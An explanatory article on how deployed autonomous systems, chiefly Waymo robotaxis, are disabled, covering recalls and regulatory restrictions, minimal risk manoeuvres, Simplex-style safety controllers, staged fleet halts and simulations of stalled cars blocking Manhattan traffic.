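# Disabling deployed autonomous systems: engineering, safety and sanctions

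## What is switched off, and for what purpose

An autonomous system is a machine or service in which software, rather than a person, chooses what to do next. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots, share-trading programs, some hospital software and online AI services. Disabling such a system means taking its software, or some of the software's functions, out of service after the system has been deployed.

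People disable systems to prevent harm, and sometimes to penalise somebody for breaking a rule. Everyday words such as "shut down", "banned" and "recalled" don't make clear which purpose applies. They also leave it unclear whether the stop applies to one trip, one function, one car, or every car that runs the same software.

### Model, platform and operator

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. In this example, the platform is the car itself, including its motor, brakes and doors. The decision model is the software that determines when to brake, turn or pull over. Engineers write part of it and train part of it on data. Waymo is the operator, the company that runs the service and is legally responsible for it.

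An autonomous driving system and the vehicle it runs in can change independently. Electrek reports that Waymo's sixth-generation driving system runs in two vehicles, the Zeekr-built Ojai minivan and the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The company's Jaguar I-Pace cars keep the fifth generation, according to Gizmodo. A person can still drive a Jaguar when its autonomous driving software is switched off.

American regulators already treat the driving system as a product separate from the car. In June 2026 Waymo announced a recall because its software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. In its letter to the company, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) listed the product as the fifth-generation driving system, up to 3,871 units, rather than the Jaguar it was installed in.

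Legal duties fall on a company. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing autonomous technology, so Waymo is the manufacturer of driverless cars that Jaguar built. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The definitions also allow for a private owner who gets the driving system from the manufacturer as a service, so an order against the company can switch off a function of somebody else's car.

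### The basic driving terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard at length, and California has largely copied it into its rules. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. It includes the sensors and on-board computers as well as the decision model. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed the system to work in, such as certain roads, hours and weather.

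Fallback is the response when the system fails in a way that affects its driving, or when the car leaves its ODD. In some cars, a person in the driver's seat must then take over. A driverless taxi has nobody in that seat, so the ADS has to stop the car itself. The driving action that does this, such as pulling over to the shoulder, is the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The stopped state that follows is the minimal risk condition (MRC), which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. An MRC is not always a safe state, because the lowest risk available at that moment may still be too high.

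In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives the car information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes in real time. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD, calls a remote operator, passes through with the operator's help, and then continues alone. If the radio link fails partway through, an onboard system must still be able to stop the car sensibly.

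Most such stops happen without anyone ordering them. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might begin a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), including a faulty sensor, a lost radio connection, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the driving.

### From a cancelled trip to a deleted model

The measures below for deliberately disabling a system run from the mildest to the most severe, judged by how much stops working and how hard it is to restore. Severity is a poor guide to safety. For example, stopping a car in a fast lane is more severe than letting it drive on to the next exit, and may be more dangerous.

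A mild way to disable a system is to cancel its task. For example, a remote assistant can give a self-driving car a revised goal, so that it cancels a trip or avoids a street. The model, the car and the service all keep working, and another instruction undoes the change.

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) narrows the conditions in which the software may drive without changing the software itself. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can cut the number of cars in an area, exclude a type of road or weather, shorten the hours of operation or require a person in the vehicle. Its order of November 2026 bars Waymo's driverless cars only from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Emergency officials can also impose a temporary restriction by messaging the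 company, which then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area.

Operators also restrict their own systems. After one of its cars drove into a flooded road in spring 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Such a restriction keeps the cars away from the conditions that trigger the fault but does not remove the fault itself. The operator can lift the restriction by changing a setting, unless a regulator imposed it and must first agree.

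Engineers can also remove one function or roll the software back to an earlier version, leaving the rest of the driving system in use. California's orders can target a single feature, because they stop the manufacturer from deploying affected cars with that feature switched on. A rollback is quick to reverse if the newer version is still on file, but it also removes unrelated changes made in the newer version. When Waymo corrected how its cars behaved around stopped school buses in November 2025, the same release contained other improvements, as the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows. Rolling back that release would have removed both the correction and the improvements. A rollback also helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

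The next step is to switch off the decision model and hand the car to a fallback or a person. This is simple with someone in the driver's seat, and Californian law calls the result, in which a human drives and the ADS is off, "conventional mode". In an empty car, other equipment must take over. Waymo says its cars have secondary braking, steering and power, and separate collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond. This description does not measure how well the backups perform. A remote assistant cannot take over, because assistants only advise a driving system that is still running. A remote driver could, if the car has the equipment and the connection holds. Once the car has come to rest in an MRC, switching the model on again takes more than a command. Kröger and Brettin cite an international standard, ISO 23793-1, under which resuming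 operation always requires human interaction with the system.

Immobilising the platform goes further and stops the car from moving under anyone's control. Police or firefighters may want this when a car is about to enter the scene of an accident. California therefore requires companies to have remote staff whom officials can reach within 30 seconds and who can immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. The voice link must keep working while the car is immobilised. The car is easy to release if it is sound and someone is available to authorise the release. Otherwise, someone has to tow it.

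An operator or regulator can withdraw the whole fleet. Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars blocked flooded intersections, and told riders that it would return when road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). The software and the cars remained intact, and nobody had ordered the pause as a punishment. The cars can drive themselves back to the depot if the operator still trusts the model; otherwise, the company needs people to fetch them.

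The last step is deletion, which erases the decision model and all its backup copies but leaves the cars able to take another model or a human driver. A complete deletion is irreversible, although a company that has kept its training data and program code could build a similar model. If even one copy survives, the model can be restored. California's rules provide for restricting, suspending and revoking permits, but none of these actions by itself erases any software.

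### One model in a thousand cars

When a human driver makes a dangerous mistake, an authority can revoke that driver's licence and leave everyone else on the road. Other drivers may make the same mistake, but they do so independently. Cars that run the same version of a decision model, however, all share its faults.

Suppose a thousand people drive up to a flooded road, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of driving in. On average one car ends up in the water, and rarely more than three or four do. Now suppose one model drives all thousand cars, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has a fault that makes it drive into floodwater. The average is still one car, but the number is almost always zero and otherwise a thousand. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around the average, rises from about 1 to about 32. Real fleets fall between these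 extremes because cars reach the water at different speeds and depths.

The flood recall of May 2026 shows how one flaw can affect a whole fleet. Waymo's chronology, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), begins with one unoccupied car at a flooded stretch of road on 20 April. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that the subsequent recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators put the defect rate at 100 per cent. Every recalled car therefore had the flaw, though not every one would necessarily have driven into water. The recall included both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so different bodywork gave no protection. Failures can also cluster in one place. On 5 November 2026, according to the DMV spokesperson whom Kelety quotes, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone.

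A shared model spreads repairs as widely as faults. Waymo changed its operations on the day of the April flood incident. Its school-bus correction reached all affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, faster than a driving school could retrain thousands of people.

Switching off a faulty model disables every vehicle that runs it and has no other means of driving, including those nowhere near the conditions that trigger the fault. A person at the wheel, a separate backup system or a second version of the software without the defect reduces the disruption. An order can also reduce it by covering fewer vehicles. For example, when California immediately suspends a permit because of an open federal recall, the suspension applies only to the vehicles under that recall.

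### Safety measure or sanction

A safety measure aims to prevent future harm, while a sanction is a burden that an authority imposes because of a past wrong. The two cannot be told apart by their cost, because a company whose cars stand idle loses the same fares in either case.

Safety measures and sanctions require different evidence. Evidence of danger is enough to justify a safety measure, even if nobody is to blame and the facts are incomplete. For the most urgent cases, California's test is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood that severe injury may occur, or get worse, unless operations are restricted or stopped before an investigation can finish. A sanction requires proof of a breach, for example that a company gave the regulator misleading information or ignored its requests.

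A remote assistant, an operator's safety team or a firefighter at the scene can take a safety measure within seconds, but only a body with legal authority can impose a sanction, normally after giving notice and a chance to reply. California ordinarily gives the manufacturer 30 days' written notice before an order takes effect. An order based on imminent hazard can take effect immediately, with a hearing afterwards if the manufacturer asks for one.

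In principle, a safety measure lasts as long as the danger, so the system can return once it has been repaired or the weather has improved. A sanction lasts as long as the wrong deserves, so the system could stay off the road even after engineers had fixed it. In California, a suspension can be a sanction, because the grounds for it include misconduct, such as failing to answer a request for information, as well as danger. But it ends like a safety measure, because the rules set no fixed term for either ground and the department must lift the order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies.

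One order can be both a safety measure and a punishment. Suppose a company misreports a braking fault and the regulator suspends its permit. The suspension protects the public while nobody knows how serious the fault is, and it also punishes the company for the false report. Repairing the brakes would end the danger, but the regulator would still have a reason to punish the company.

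## Engineering theory and standards for stopping safely

A machine may be moving when the order arrives to disable the decision model that controls it. Engineers therefore have to plan what will slow the machine down, where it will stop and who will collect it.

The plan for stopping a driverless car safely has five steps. The car or a remote monitor detects the fault, and the system selects a fallback. The car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and remains at rest in a minimal risk condition (MRC). Finally, it returns to service or leaves the road, perhaps on a tow truck.

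An undetected fault triggers no fallback. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) unnoticed because nothing on board monitors the relevant limit. It may keep driving well enough, but if a part then breaks, the car is in conditions where its engineers never designed it to stop. A sharply defined limit can also make the car switch in and out of its ODD many times in an hour, for example if humidity must stay below 90 per cent and hovers around that value. One remedy is to set two thresholds, so that the car stops at 90 per cent and doesn't resume until the air is much drier.

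The choice of fallback depends on which of the car's systems still work. ISO 23793 covers stopping straight ahead, within the lane and on the road shoulder. A straight stop needs little more than brakes. An in-lane stop also needs steering and some way to locate the lane. A shoulder stop requires the car to detect whether anyone is in the way.

The manoeuvre can itself cause harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a case in which a Cruise driverless taxi stopped after striking a pedestrian, then pulled to the side of the road, dragging the person along. Staying stopped while other traffic keeps coming is also risky, as is moving the car again.

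### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have several terms for how a system behaves after a fault, but they have not always agreed on the meanings. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the automotive literature and found that some authors called a system fail-operational if it kept working normally after a fault, while others used the term for a system that kept working only until it reached a stopped state. The main automotive safety standards did not define the term.

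In Stolte and colleagues' own scheme, a system is fail-unsafe if it poses an unreasonable risk when it has a given fault. Systems in the other three categories avoid that risk. A fail-safe system does so by giving up its function and moving to a well-defined condition. A fail-degraded system keeps its function at reduced performance, and a fail-operational system keeps it at normal performance.

They illustrate the scheme with electronic steering, in which two motors turn the wheels together. If motor A develops a fault and a protective mechanism makes it go slack, so that it exerts no force, the motor has failed safe. If motor B alone can then supply all the force the design requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If motor B can't supply enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-unsafe,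 even though motor A failed safe as designed.

The label "fail-operational" applies only to particular faults. A steering system with two motors, for example, might keep working after losing either motor but not after losing both. A company that calls its car fail-operational therefore tells the public little unless it also lists the faults the label covers.

Fail-safe design is easiest for machines with a harmless resting state. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Cutting power immediately relies on very few parts and suits machines such as conveyor belts. A car that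 lost all power at 100 km/h would roll on with nothing steering it, because it needs power to steer and brake. Once stationary, it still needs power for its hazard lights and radio, so a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) comes closest to a category 2 stop.

Graceful degradation avoids or at least postpones a stop. Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that a car store a description of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, and narrow it while driving according to what still works. A sensor fault that shortens the car's view would bar it from some roads but not others.

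For illustration, suppose a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it can detect obstacles 150 metres away, it can stop in time from about 130 km/h. If a fault cuts its detection range to 40 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 64 km/h. At that speed, the car has to leave the motorway but can still take its passenger home through town.

Colwell's proof of concept shows that the approach is feasible, but not whether it would prevent crashes. The system also depends on the car measuring its own condition correctly. If a sensor loses half its range and the car does not detect the loss, the system will not narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

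### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A fallback is of little use unless engineers trust it more than the software it replaces. They cannot test a learned model in every situation, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as still infeasible. The paper turns instead to Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to be able to try a new controller on a dangerous system, or update one while the system was running.

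Simplex has three parts, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal conditions, but its safety is not guaranteed. A simple safety controller performs less well but can keep the system out of danger. A monitor switches between the two. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the monitor and the safety controller in advance, and the high-performance controller can stay uncertified.

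*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for a backup that works on different principles from the complex main controller, especially where the main controller includes learned components. One reason is that a second copy of the main controller, though less work to install, would contain the same design faults.

Deciding when to switch controllers is the hard part, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule, under which the complex controller may continue if it would be safe for it to keep control for one more interval and for the safety controller then to take over permanently.

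Take an invented case in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The safety controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks ten times a second. With v for speed, a for braking and t for the interval between checks, the monitor may leave the complex controller in charge as long as

gap − v × t ≥ v² ÷ 2a.

The right-hand side is the stopping distance, 22.5 metres. The car covers another 1.5 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the safety controller before the gap falls below 24 metres. If it switches at 20 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at 18 km/h even though the safety controller brakes as designed.

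In traffic, the monitor also has to predict how other vehicles will move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes, while the car is driving, all the positions the car could reach over a short period. The result holds only if the opposing vehicle keeps its speed and direction, as the paper assumes. The guarantee also fails if the monitor or safety controller malfunctions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor and both controllers run on one computer and it burns out, the protection is lost.

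Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, described a variant that uses checks during operation instead of proving beforehand that the backup is safe. This lets engineers use a neural network even as the backup. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of modelled F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, and the researchers proved that the checks prevented collisions between the modelled aircraft.

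In aviation, the approach is called run-time assurance, and the standard practice ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to keep an aircraft with complex functions within safe bounds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify advanced controllers this way, with the proof of safety resting on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup.

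Stopping a car safely is harder in practice than in theory. Braking is simple enough to verify, but it may be the wrong action in a fast lane. Pulling over requires the car to recognise the shoulder and find a gap in the traffic, which are the tasks engineers needed a learned model for in the first place.

### Keeping the stop independent of the model and the link

ISO 23793-1 treats the MRM as a function inside the automated driving system (ADS), whereas Brettin and colleagues want a dedicated system for it. The difference may not matter much after a burst tyre or in sudden fog, because the ADS still works and can use all its information about the road. But if someone disables the decision model because it is faulty, an MRM that uses the same model has the same fault. For example, a car whose model misjudges barriers could steer into one while pulling over.

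Full separation is expensive because it can require extra sensors, computers and power supplies, so designers sometimes settle for partial separation. Stolte and colleagues describe a German research design with an emergency system called Safe Halt. During normal driving, the main software continually produces an emergency path and a maximum speed for each part of it, which Safe Halt uses to stop the car if the main software crashes. If the main software misread the road when it planned the path, the error will affect the emergency stop unless a separate check catches it.

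A network link is even less reliable, because the company doesn't control the phone masts. In Wuhan, driverless taxis stopped on public roads after losing their link to the cloud. BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remotely operated vehicles that Brettin and colleagues quote, requires vehicles to have enough self-driving ability on board to perform an MRM when the link fails. According to the guide, braking straight ahead will often be risky.

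Brettin and colleagues point out that a car has no dependable backup while a person is driving it remotely through roadworks. If the link drops, the only system left on board is the ADS, which already needed help with the roadworks. Companies nonetheless often present remote driving as a way past the limits of the ADS.

One proposal is to define a separate operational design domain for remote driving, limited to places and conditions where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the remote link. For example, the automated driving system might handle a motorway only in dry weather, while the remote driving system could also handle rain, but neither could handle snow. An authority could then permit the car on that road in summer and refuse it in winter. Readiness would be judged by what the car can do alone, so a patchy radio network would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

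The proposal has a drawback, which the paper acknowledges. A system that can always reach an MRC without a human fallback is already highly automated, and it would have to work in the conditions the ADS couldn't handle. This makes remote driving much less appealing as a shortcut. The paper illustrates the idea with a worked use case but doesn't test it on a vehicle.

Another proposal, the free corridor method developed by several German researchers, requires less of the car. The remote driver always keeps a stretch of road ahead clear so that the car can brake within it if the link fails, but this does not address the risk from vehicles behind.

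### Why a stopped car may still be unsafe

Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition (MRC) is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues report that the draft of ISO 21448 treated the two as the same, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. They agree with ISO/TR 4804. A safe state must keep risk below an accepted threshold, whereas BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. A car stopped unlit in a tunnel may be in the best condition available to it while the risk remains far above the threshold.

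Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that stopping reduces risk only if other road users can cope with a stationary car. Drivers can go round it on a wide street, but on a narrow one it may hold up an ambulance, even though it has hit nobody and its sensors detect no danger.

German law requires an automated vehicle to be removed immediately if its minimal-risk condition endangers traffic or obstructs its flow. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) calls the provision contradictory because every such condition leaves some risk, so a literal reading would forbid the cars altogether. The rule is sensible if read less literally, as meaning that a car is not entitled to stay where it is merely because it has reached a minimal-risk condition.

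SAE's definition lets the MRC vary with the type of system failure, so a badly equipped car meets a lower standard than a well-equipped one. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes two terms to address this. The attainable MRC is the best stop the car can manage with its ADS in its present state. The expected MRC is the stop that a working ADS could achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

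If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane satisfies both definitions. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the car can do, but the ADS has still failed, because a car with working sensors could have driven to the shoulder. The distinction also affects how cars are classified. If any stop the car manages counts as an MRC, a system that can only stop in its lane meets the standard for driving without a human fallback.

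Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, call for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) to match different kinds of failure. In Kröger and Brettin's summary of their argument, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on the combination of how often the cars carry out minimal risk manoeuvres, how risky the resulting position is, and how fast someone resolves the situation. A poor stopping place might be tolerable if cars used it once in a decade and help came within minutes.

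For a single stop, position and waiting time can be combined in a simple sum:

total risk = manoeuvre risk + hazard rate at the position × waiting time.

The following figures are invented. A car with a partial fault can stop in its lane at once, with a 0.00001 chance of a collision during the manoeuvre and a 0.002 chance per hour of being hit while it stands there. It can instead drive to the shoulder, which raises the chance of a collision during the manoeuvre to 0.0002 but lowers the chance of being hit afterwards to 0.0001 per hour. Help takes 45 minutes to arrive in either case.

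| | Manoeuvre risk | Hazard rate × waiting time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0.00001 | 0.002 × 0.75 = 0.0015 | 0.00151 |
| Limp to shoulder | 0.0002 | 0.0001 × 0.75 = 0.000075 | 0.000275 |

The manoeuvre itself is twenty times as dangerous when limping as when stopping in place, but limping is still more than five times safer overall. It remains the better choice unless its manoeuvre risk exceeds about 0.0014, for instance because the fault has also damaged the steering. The choice also depends on how quickly help arrives. With these figures, the two options are equally safe if the wait is six minutes, so the car should stay where it is if a remote assistant can clear the problem in two.

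Multiplying the total by the number of stops accounts for their frequency, which Gyllenhammar and colleagues emphasise. If each car in a fleet stopped in its lane once every 1,000 hours, the stops would cause about 1.5 collisions per million hours of operation. However, the sum does not account for severity, and a lorry hitting a stationary car at motorway speed is much worse than a scrape on the way to the shoulder. There are also no dependable values for most of the terms.

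### After the car has stopped

Most research on MRMs covers only the period until the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin's August 2026 preprint examines what happens afterwards. Its list of nearly 30 causes of stopping falls into three groups: failures within the ODD, reaching the limits of the ODD, and events the designers did not consider. The cause determines what can happen next. A car that stopped for heavy rain can drive on once the rain ends, whereas a car whose power supply has failed cannot move by itself.

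The researchers drew scenario trees for five of the causes. Each tree starts from one cause, such as the failure of the internal power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions until every branch reaches an end state. The researchers developed the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants.

In most cases the car could begin a minimal risk manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design, so the researchers ask whether somebody outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system, because staying put was riskier. A stop on the shoulder could also become unsafe as traffic changed.

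The trees are good for finding situations that nobody has planned for, but their branches have no probabilities, so they cannot show how common those situations are. A group of eight people will also miss things. The study covers privately owned cars and leaves out driverless taxis.

Its main finding is a gap in the rules. Under EU law, a fully automated vehicle may leave its MRC only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. The researchers found no instructions for removing a defective car from the road while the cause remains. The rules also leave open what to do after a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a car that can otherwise drive. EU law leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. German and Swiss rules also require the operator to check the manoeuvres that the car proposes for its return to traffic,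 but they don't specify how to weigh one risk against another.

So a remote operator has to make the decision, and that operator may be supervising several cars and may have had nothing to do for hours before the alarm. The operator has to work out what went wrong, what is happening around the car and whether the passengers are all right, mostly from data supplied by the car that has just failed. Kröger and Brettin think operators are likely to make mistakes in this situation.

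On a motorway, a car stopped in a traffic lane should usually try to reach the shoulder or rejoin the traffic. But its link to the operator could drop halfway, the fault could make it swerve into a faster lane, and its sudden movement after standing still may confuse other drivers. Once the car is on the shoulder, rejoining fast traffic may be riskier than waiting, even if the car is working again. On city streets, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles, so the operator generally has more time.

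Sometimes both staying in place and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that engineers should prevent this situation by keeping cars off roads where an MRM would end in an unacceptable position, even if the ADS can drive there well. This rule would be demanding, because it might bar a car that had never had a fault from a long tunnel or bridge without a shoulder.

### Stopping a whole fleet

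If the fault is in a shared model, the operator may have to stop hundreds of cars at once. This changes the calculation because the cars will all need the same help and space. Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles.

In an immediate halt, every car is ordered to perform an MRM. A staged halt begins when the fleet stops accepting new trips. Cars with passengers finish their journeys or drop people off early at a suitable place. Every car then drives to a depot or parking space, where the operator disables the model.

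Suppose 600 cars are on the road and recovery crews can clear 40 an hour. After an immediate halt, the last car waits 15 hours and the average wait is seven and a half. At the invented in-lane hazard rate of 0.002 per hour, the average risk per car is about 0.015, which amounts to nine expected collisions across the fleet. In a staged halt, the cars drive for another 15 minutes on average, or 150 hours in total. They would have to crash about once every 17 hours of driving to cause as many collisions. A fault that dangerous would justify an immediate halt, but most software faults cause collisions much less often.

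The figures are for a case in which every car halts in a lane and remote staff can move none of them. If most could reach a kerb, the case for stopping immediately would be stronger. The best response also depends on the fault. If the driving model fails only on flooded roads, the operator can halt the cars near the water and bring in the others in stages. If an intruder has taken control of the software, every extra minute of driving is dangerous, and the cars may not respond to a staged order anyway.

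A staged halt also needs a way to stop cars that are out of contact. The operator can give each car a permission that expires unless the control centre renews it. If expiry triggers an emergency stop, a network failure will halt the fleet in the middle of the road. It is safer to let each car finish its current trip and block the next one, although a dangerous model then stays in use for longer.

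### Machines that cannot simply stand still

A drone with rotors falls if its motors stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay up, so the lowest-risk option for either is at first to keep flying. In a typical lost-link procedure, the aircraft holds its position or circles while it tries to regain contact, then flies to a chosen point and lands. It can wait safely only while its battery or fuel lasts. The crew has to load the route before take-off because nobody can send it once the link is lost, and air traffic controllers also need to know the route.

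If the aircraft is leaving its permitted area and no longer responds, the remaining option is flight termination. A separate device cuts the engines or opens a parachute so that the aircraft comes down where it is least likely to hurt anyone. This is a category 0 stop in the air. It sacrifices the aircraft to protect people on the ground, so a false alarm destroys a working aircraft. The device must not depend on the autopilot, because the autopilot may be what failed.

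A large ship takes a long time to stop, and once its engines are off, wind and current carry it along. It can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. Holding position in open water takes power and a working control system, so switching everything off near a coast could be the worst choice. But people are more useful as a fallback on a ship than in a car, because they often have minutes to respond rather than seconds. Brettin and colleagues cite work by Rødseth and others that defines an "operational envelope" for ships, which resembles a car's ODD but also includes the abilities of the human operators and the fallbacks available.

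Stopping a surgical robot mid-operation can leave an instrument inside a patient who cannot wait indefinitely. If the arm freezes, the patient keeps breathing and may be bleeding around the instrument. If the arm goes slack, the instrument may shift. A sensible sequence is to hold the arm steady, let the staff release and withdraw the instrument by hand, and have the surgeon finish the operation by other means. This requires a trained team and conventional instruments in the room. If the hospital disables only the software that guides the arm, the surgeon can continue with the robot under manual control, provided that the manual controls don't depend on the same software.

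## Simulations and tests of vehicles that stop

Researchers study very large stops with computer models because they can't strand thousands of cars in a working city as an experiment. Experiments with people have mostly involved one stopping car at a time, with the participant in its driver's seat or in the car behind.

### Stalled cars in Manhattan

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, asked how many disabled cars it would take to break up Manhattan's street network. They were studying hacking, but a car that stops in its lane because of a faulty update blocks traffic in the same way.

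The simulation began with 100 seconds of normal driving on a three-lane road. A random selection of the cars then froze, and the rest tried to get round them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs and continued at roughly 400 vehicles an hour per lane in the others. The runs covered everything from no disabled cars to all of them, so the 85 per cent is not a forecast. The more useful finding was that the outcome depended on the density of disabled cars and hardly at all on the amount of other traffic.

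This pattern suggested percolation, in which scattered obstacles form an unbroken barrier by chance. Such a barrier exists as soon as the cars stop, whereas an ordinary jam builds up gradually. In the model, two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car cannot weave between them.

For a two-lane road of length L with n disabled cars in each lane, the probability of a complete blockage is

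P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²), where q = (s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L) and s = 14 metres.

Here q is the chance that a given pair of disabled cars, one from each lane, blocks the road. On a road 1 kilometre long, q is about 0.028. Six disabled cars in each lane make 36 pairs, so P is about 0.64. On a three-lane road, three cars have to line up, and the full formula gives 0.15 for the same density of disabled cars. The formula closely matched the simulations. It also held when the researchers used recorded positions of American drivers' cars and treated some of the cars as disabled.

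They then calculated this probability for every street on a map of Manhattan, closed streets at random with those probabilities, and checked which intersections could still reach one another. Up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the largest connected area was no longer much bigger than the second largest, so the city had split. Above 20, almost every street was blocked.

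Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10 per cent of what would fit on Manhattan's roads bumper to bumper, or about 30 per cent of the cars present in intermediate traffic. According to Georgia Tech's press release *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), stalling 20 per cent of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic entirely, and stalling 10 per cent would be enough to stop emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. The paper's rush-hour estimates are roughly consistent with this. They put the chance of citywide disruption at over 40 per cent if one manufacturer with a tenth of the cars were hacked, and at over 95 per cent if two such manufacturers were.

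The lower figure, about five disabled cars per kilometre of lane, is the density at which disruptive jams set in. Below 10, nearly every intersection in the model still had a route to a hospital and a fire station, but jams can delay an ambulance even when its route is open.

Robotaxi fleets are small by this measure. With 2,500 disabled cars across a simulated Manhattan, more than 95 per cent of street segments stayed open. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones covered at most 3,871 driving systems across several cities. The citywide threshold is therefore more relevant to a fault in a big manufacturer's private cars. Far fewer vehicles can disrupt traffic locally. In one run, the 2,500 cars happened to block over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

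### What happens when the stalls are not random

The Manhattan model places disabled cars at random. Cars that share a decision model are more likely to stop close together, because the same flood or dead traffic light can stop all of them.

The formula implies that twelve disabled cars spread evenly over ten two-lane roads, each a kilometre long, would block only 0.1 roads on average, whereas the same twelve on one road would block it with a probability of 0.64. But 120 cars would block about six of the ten roads if spread evenly, and only one if crowded onto a single road. So the random model probably understates the disruption a small fleet can cause in a neighbourhood, and may overstate the disruption a very large stop would cause across the whole city.

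The formula also gives single-lane streets a blockage probability of 1 at any density above zero, so the model closes every such street, including those with no disabled car on them.

The model's larger omission is how traffic changes over time. Peter Yunker, one of the physicists, said in the press release that the model was static and left out traffic spilling over from blocked roads into open ones. Including this spillover would probably lower the number of stalled cars needed. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a later conference abstract by the same group (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues), reports that even a low share of hacked vehicles causes significant gridlock if the blockage lasts long enough.

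Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, worked out how such a jam grows. The test grid had 80 single-lane roads, and an average trip used five of them. One blocked road therefore cut off about 6 per cent of trips, and 40 blocked roads cut off about 90 per cent. Every 25 cars that joined the queue filled another road, which cut off more trips. This continued until the whole grid was full.

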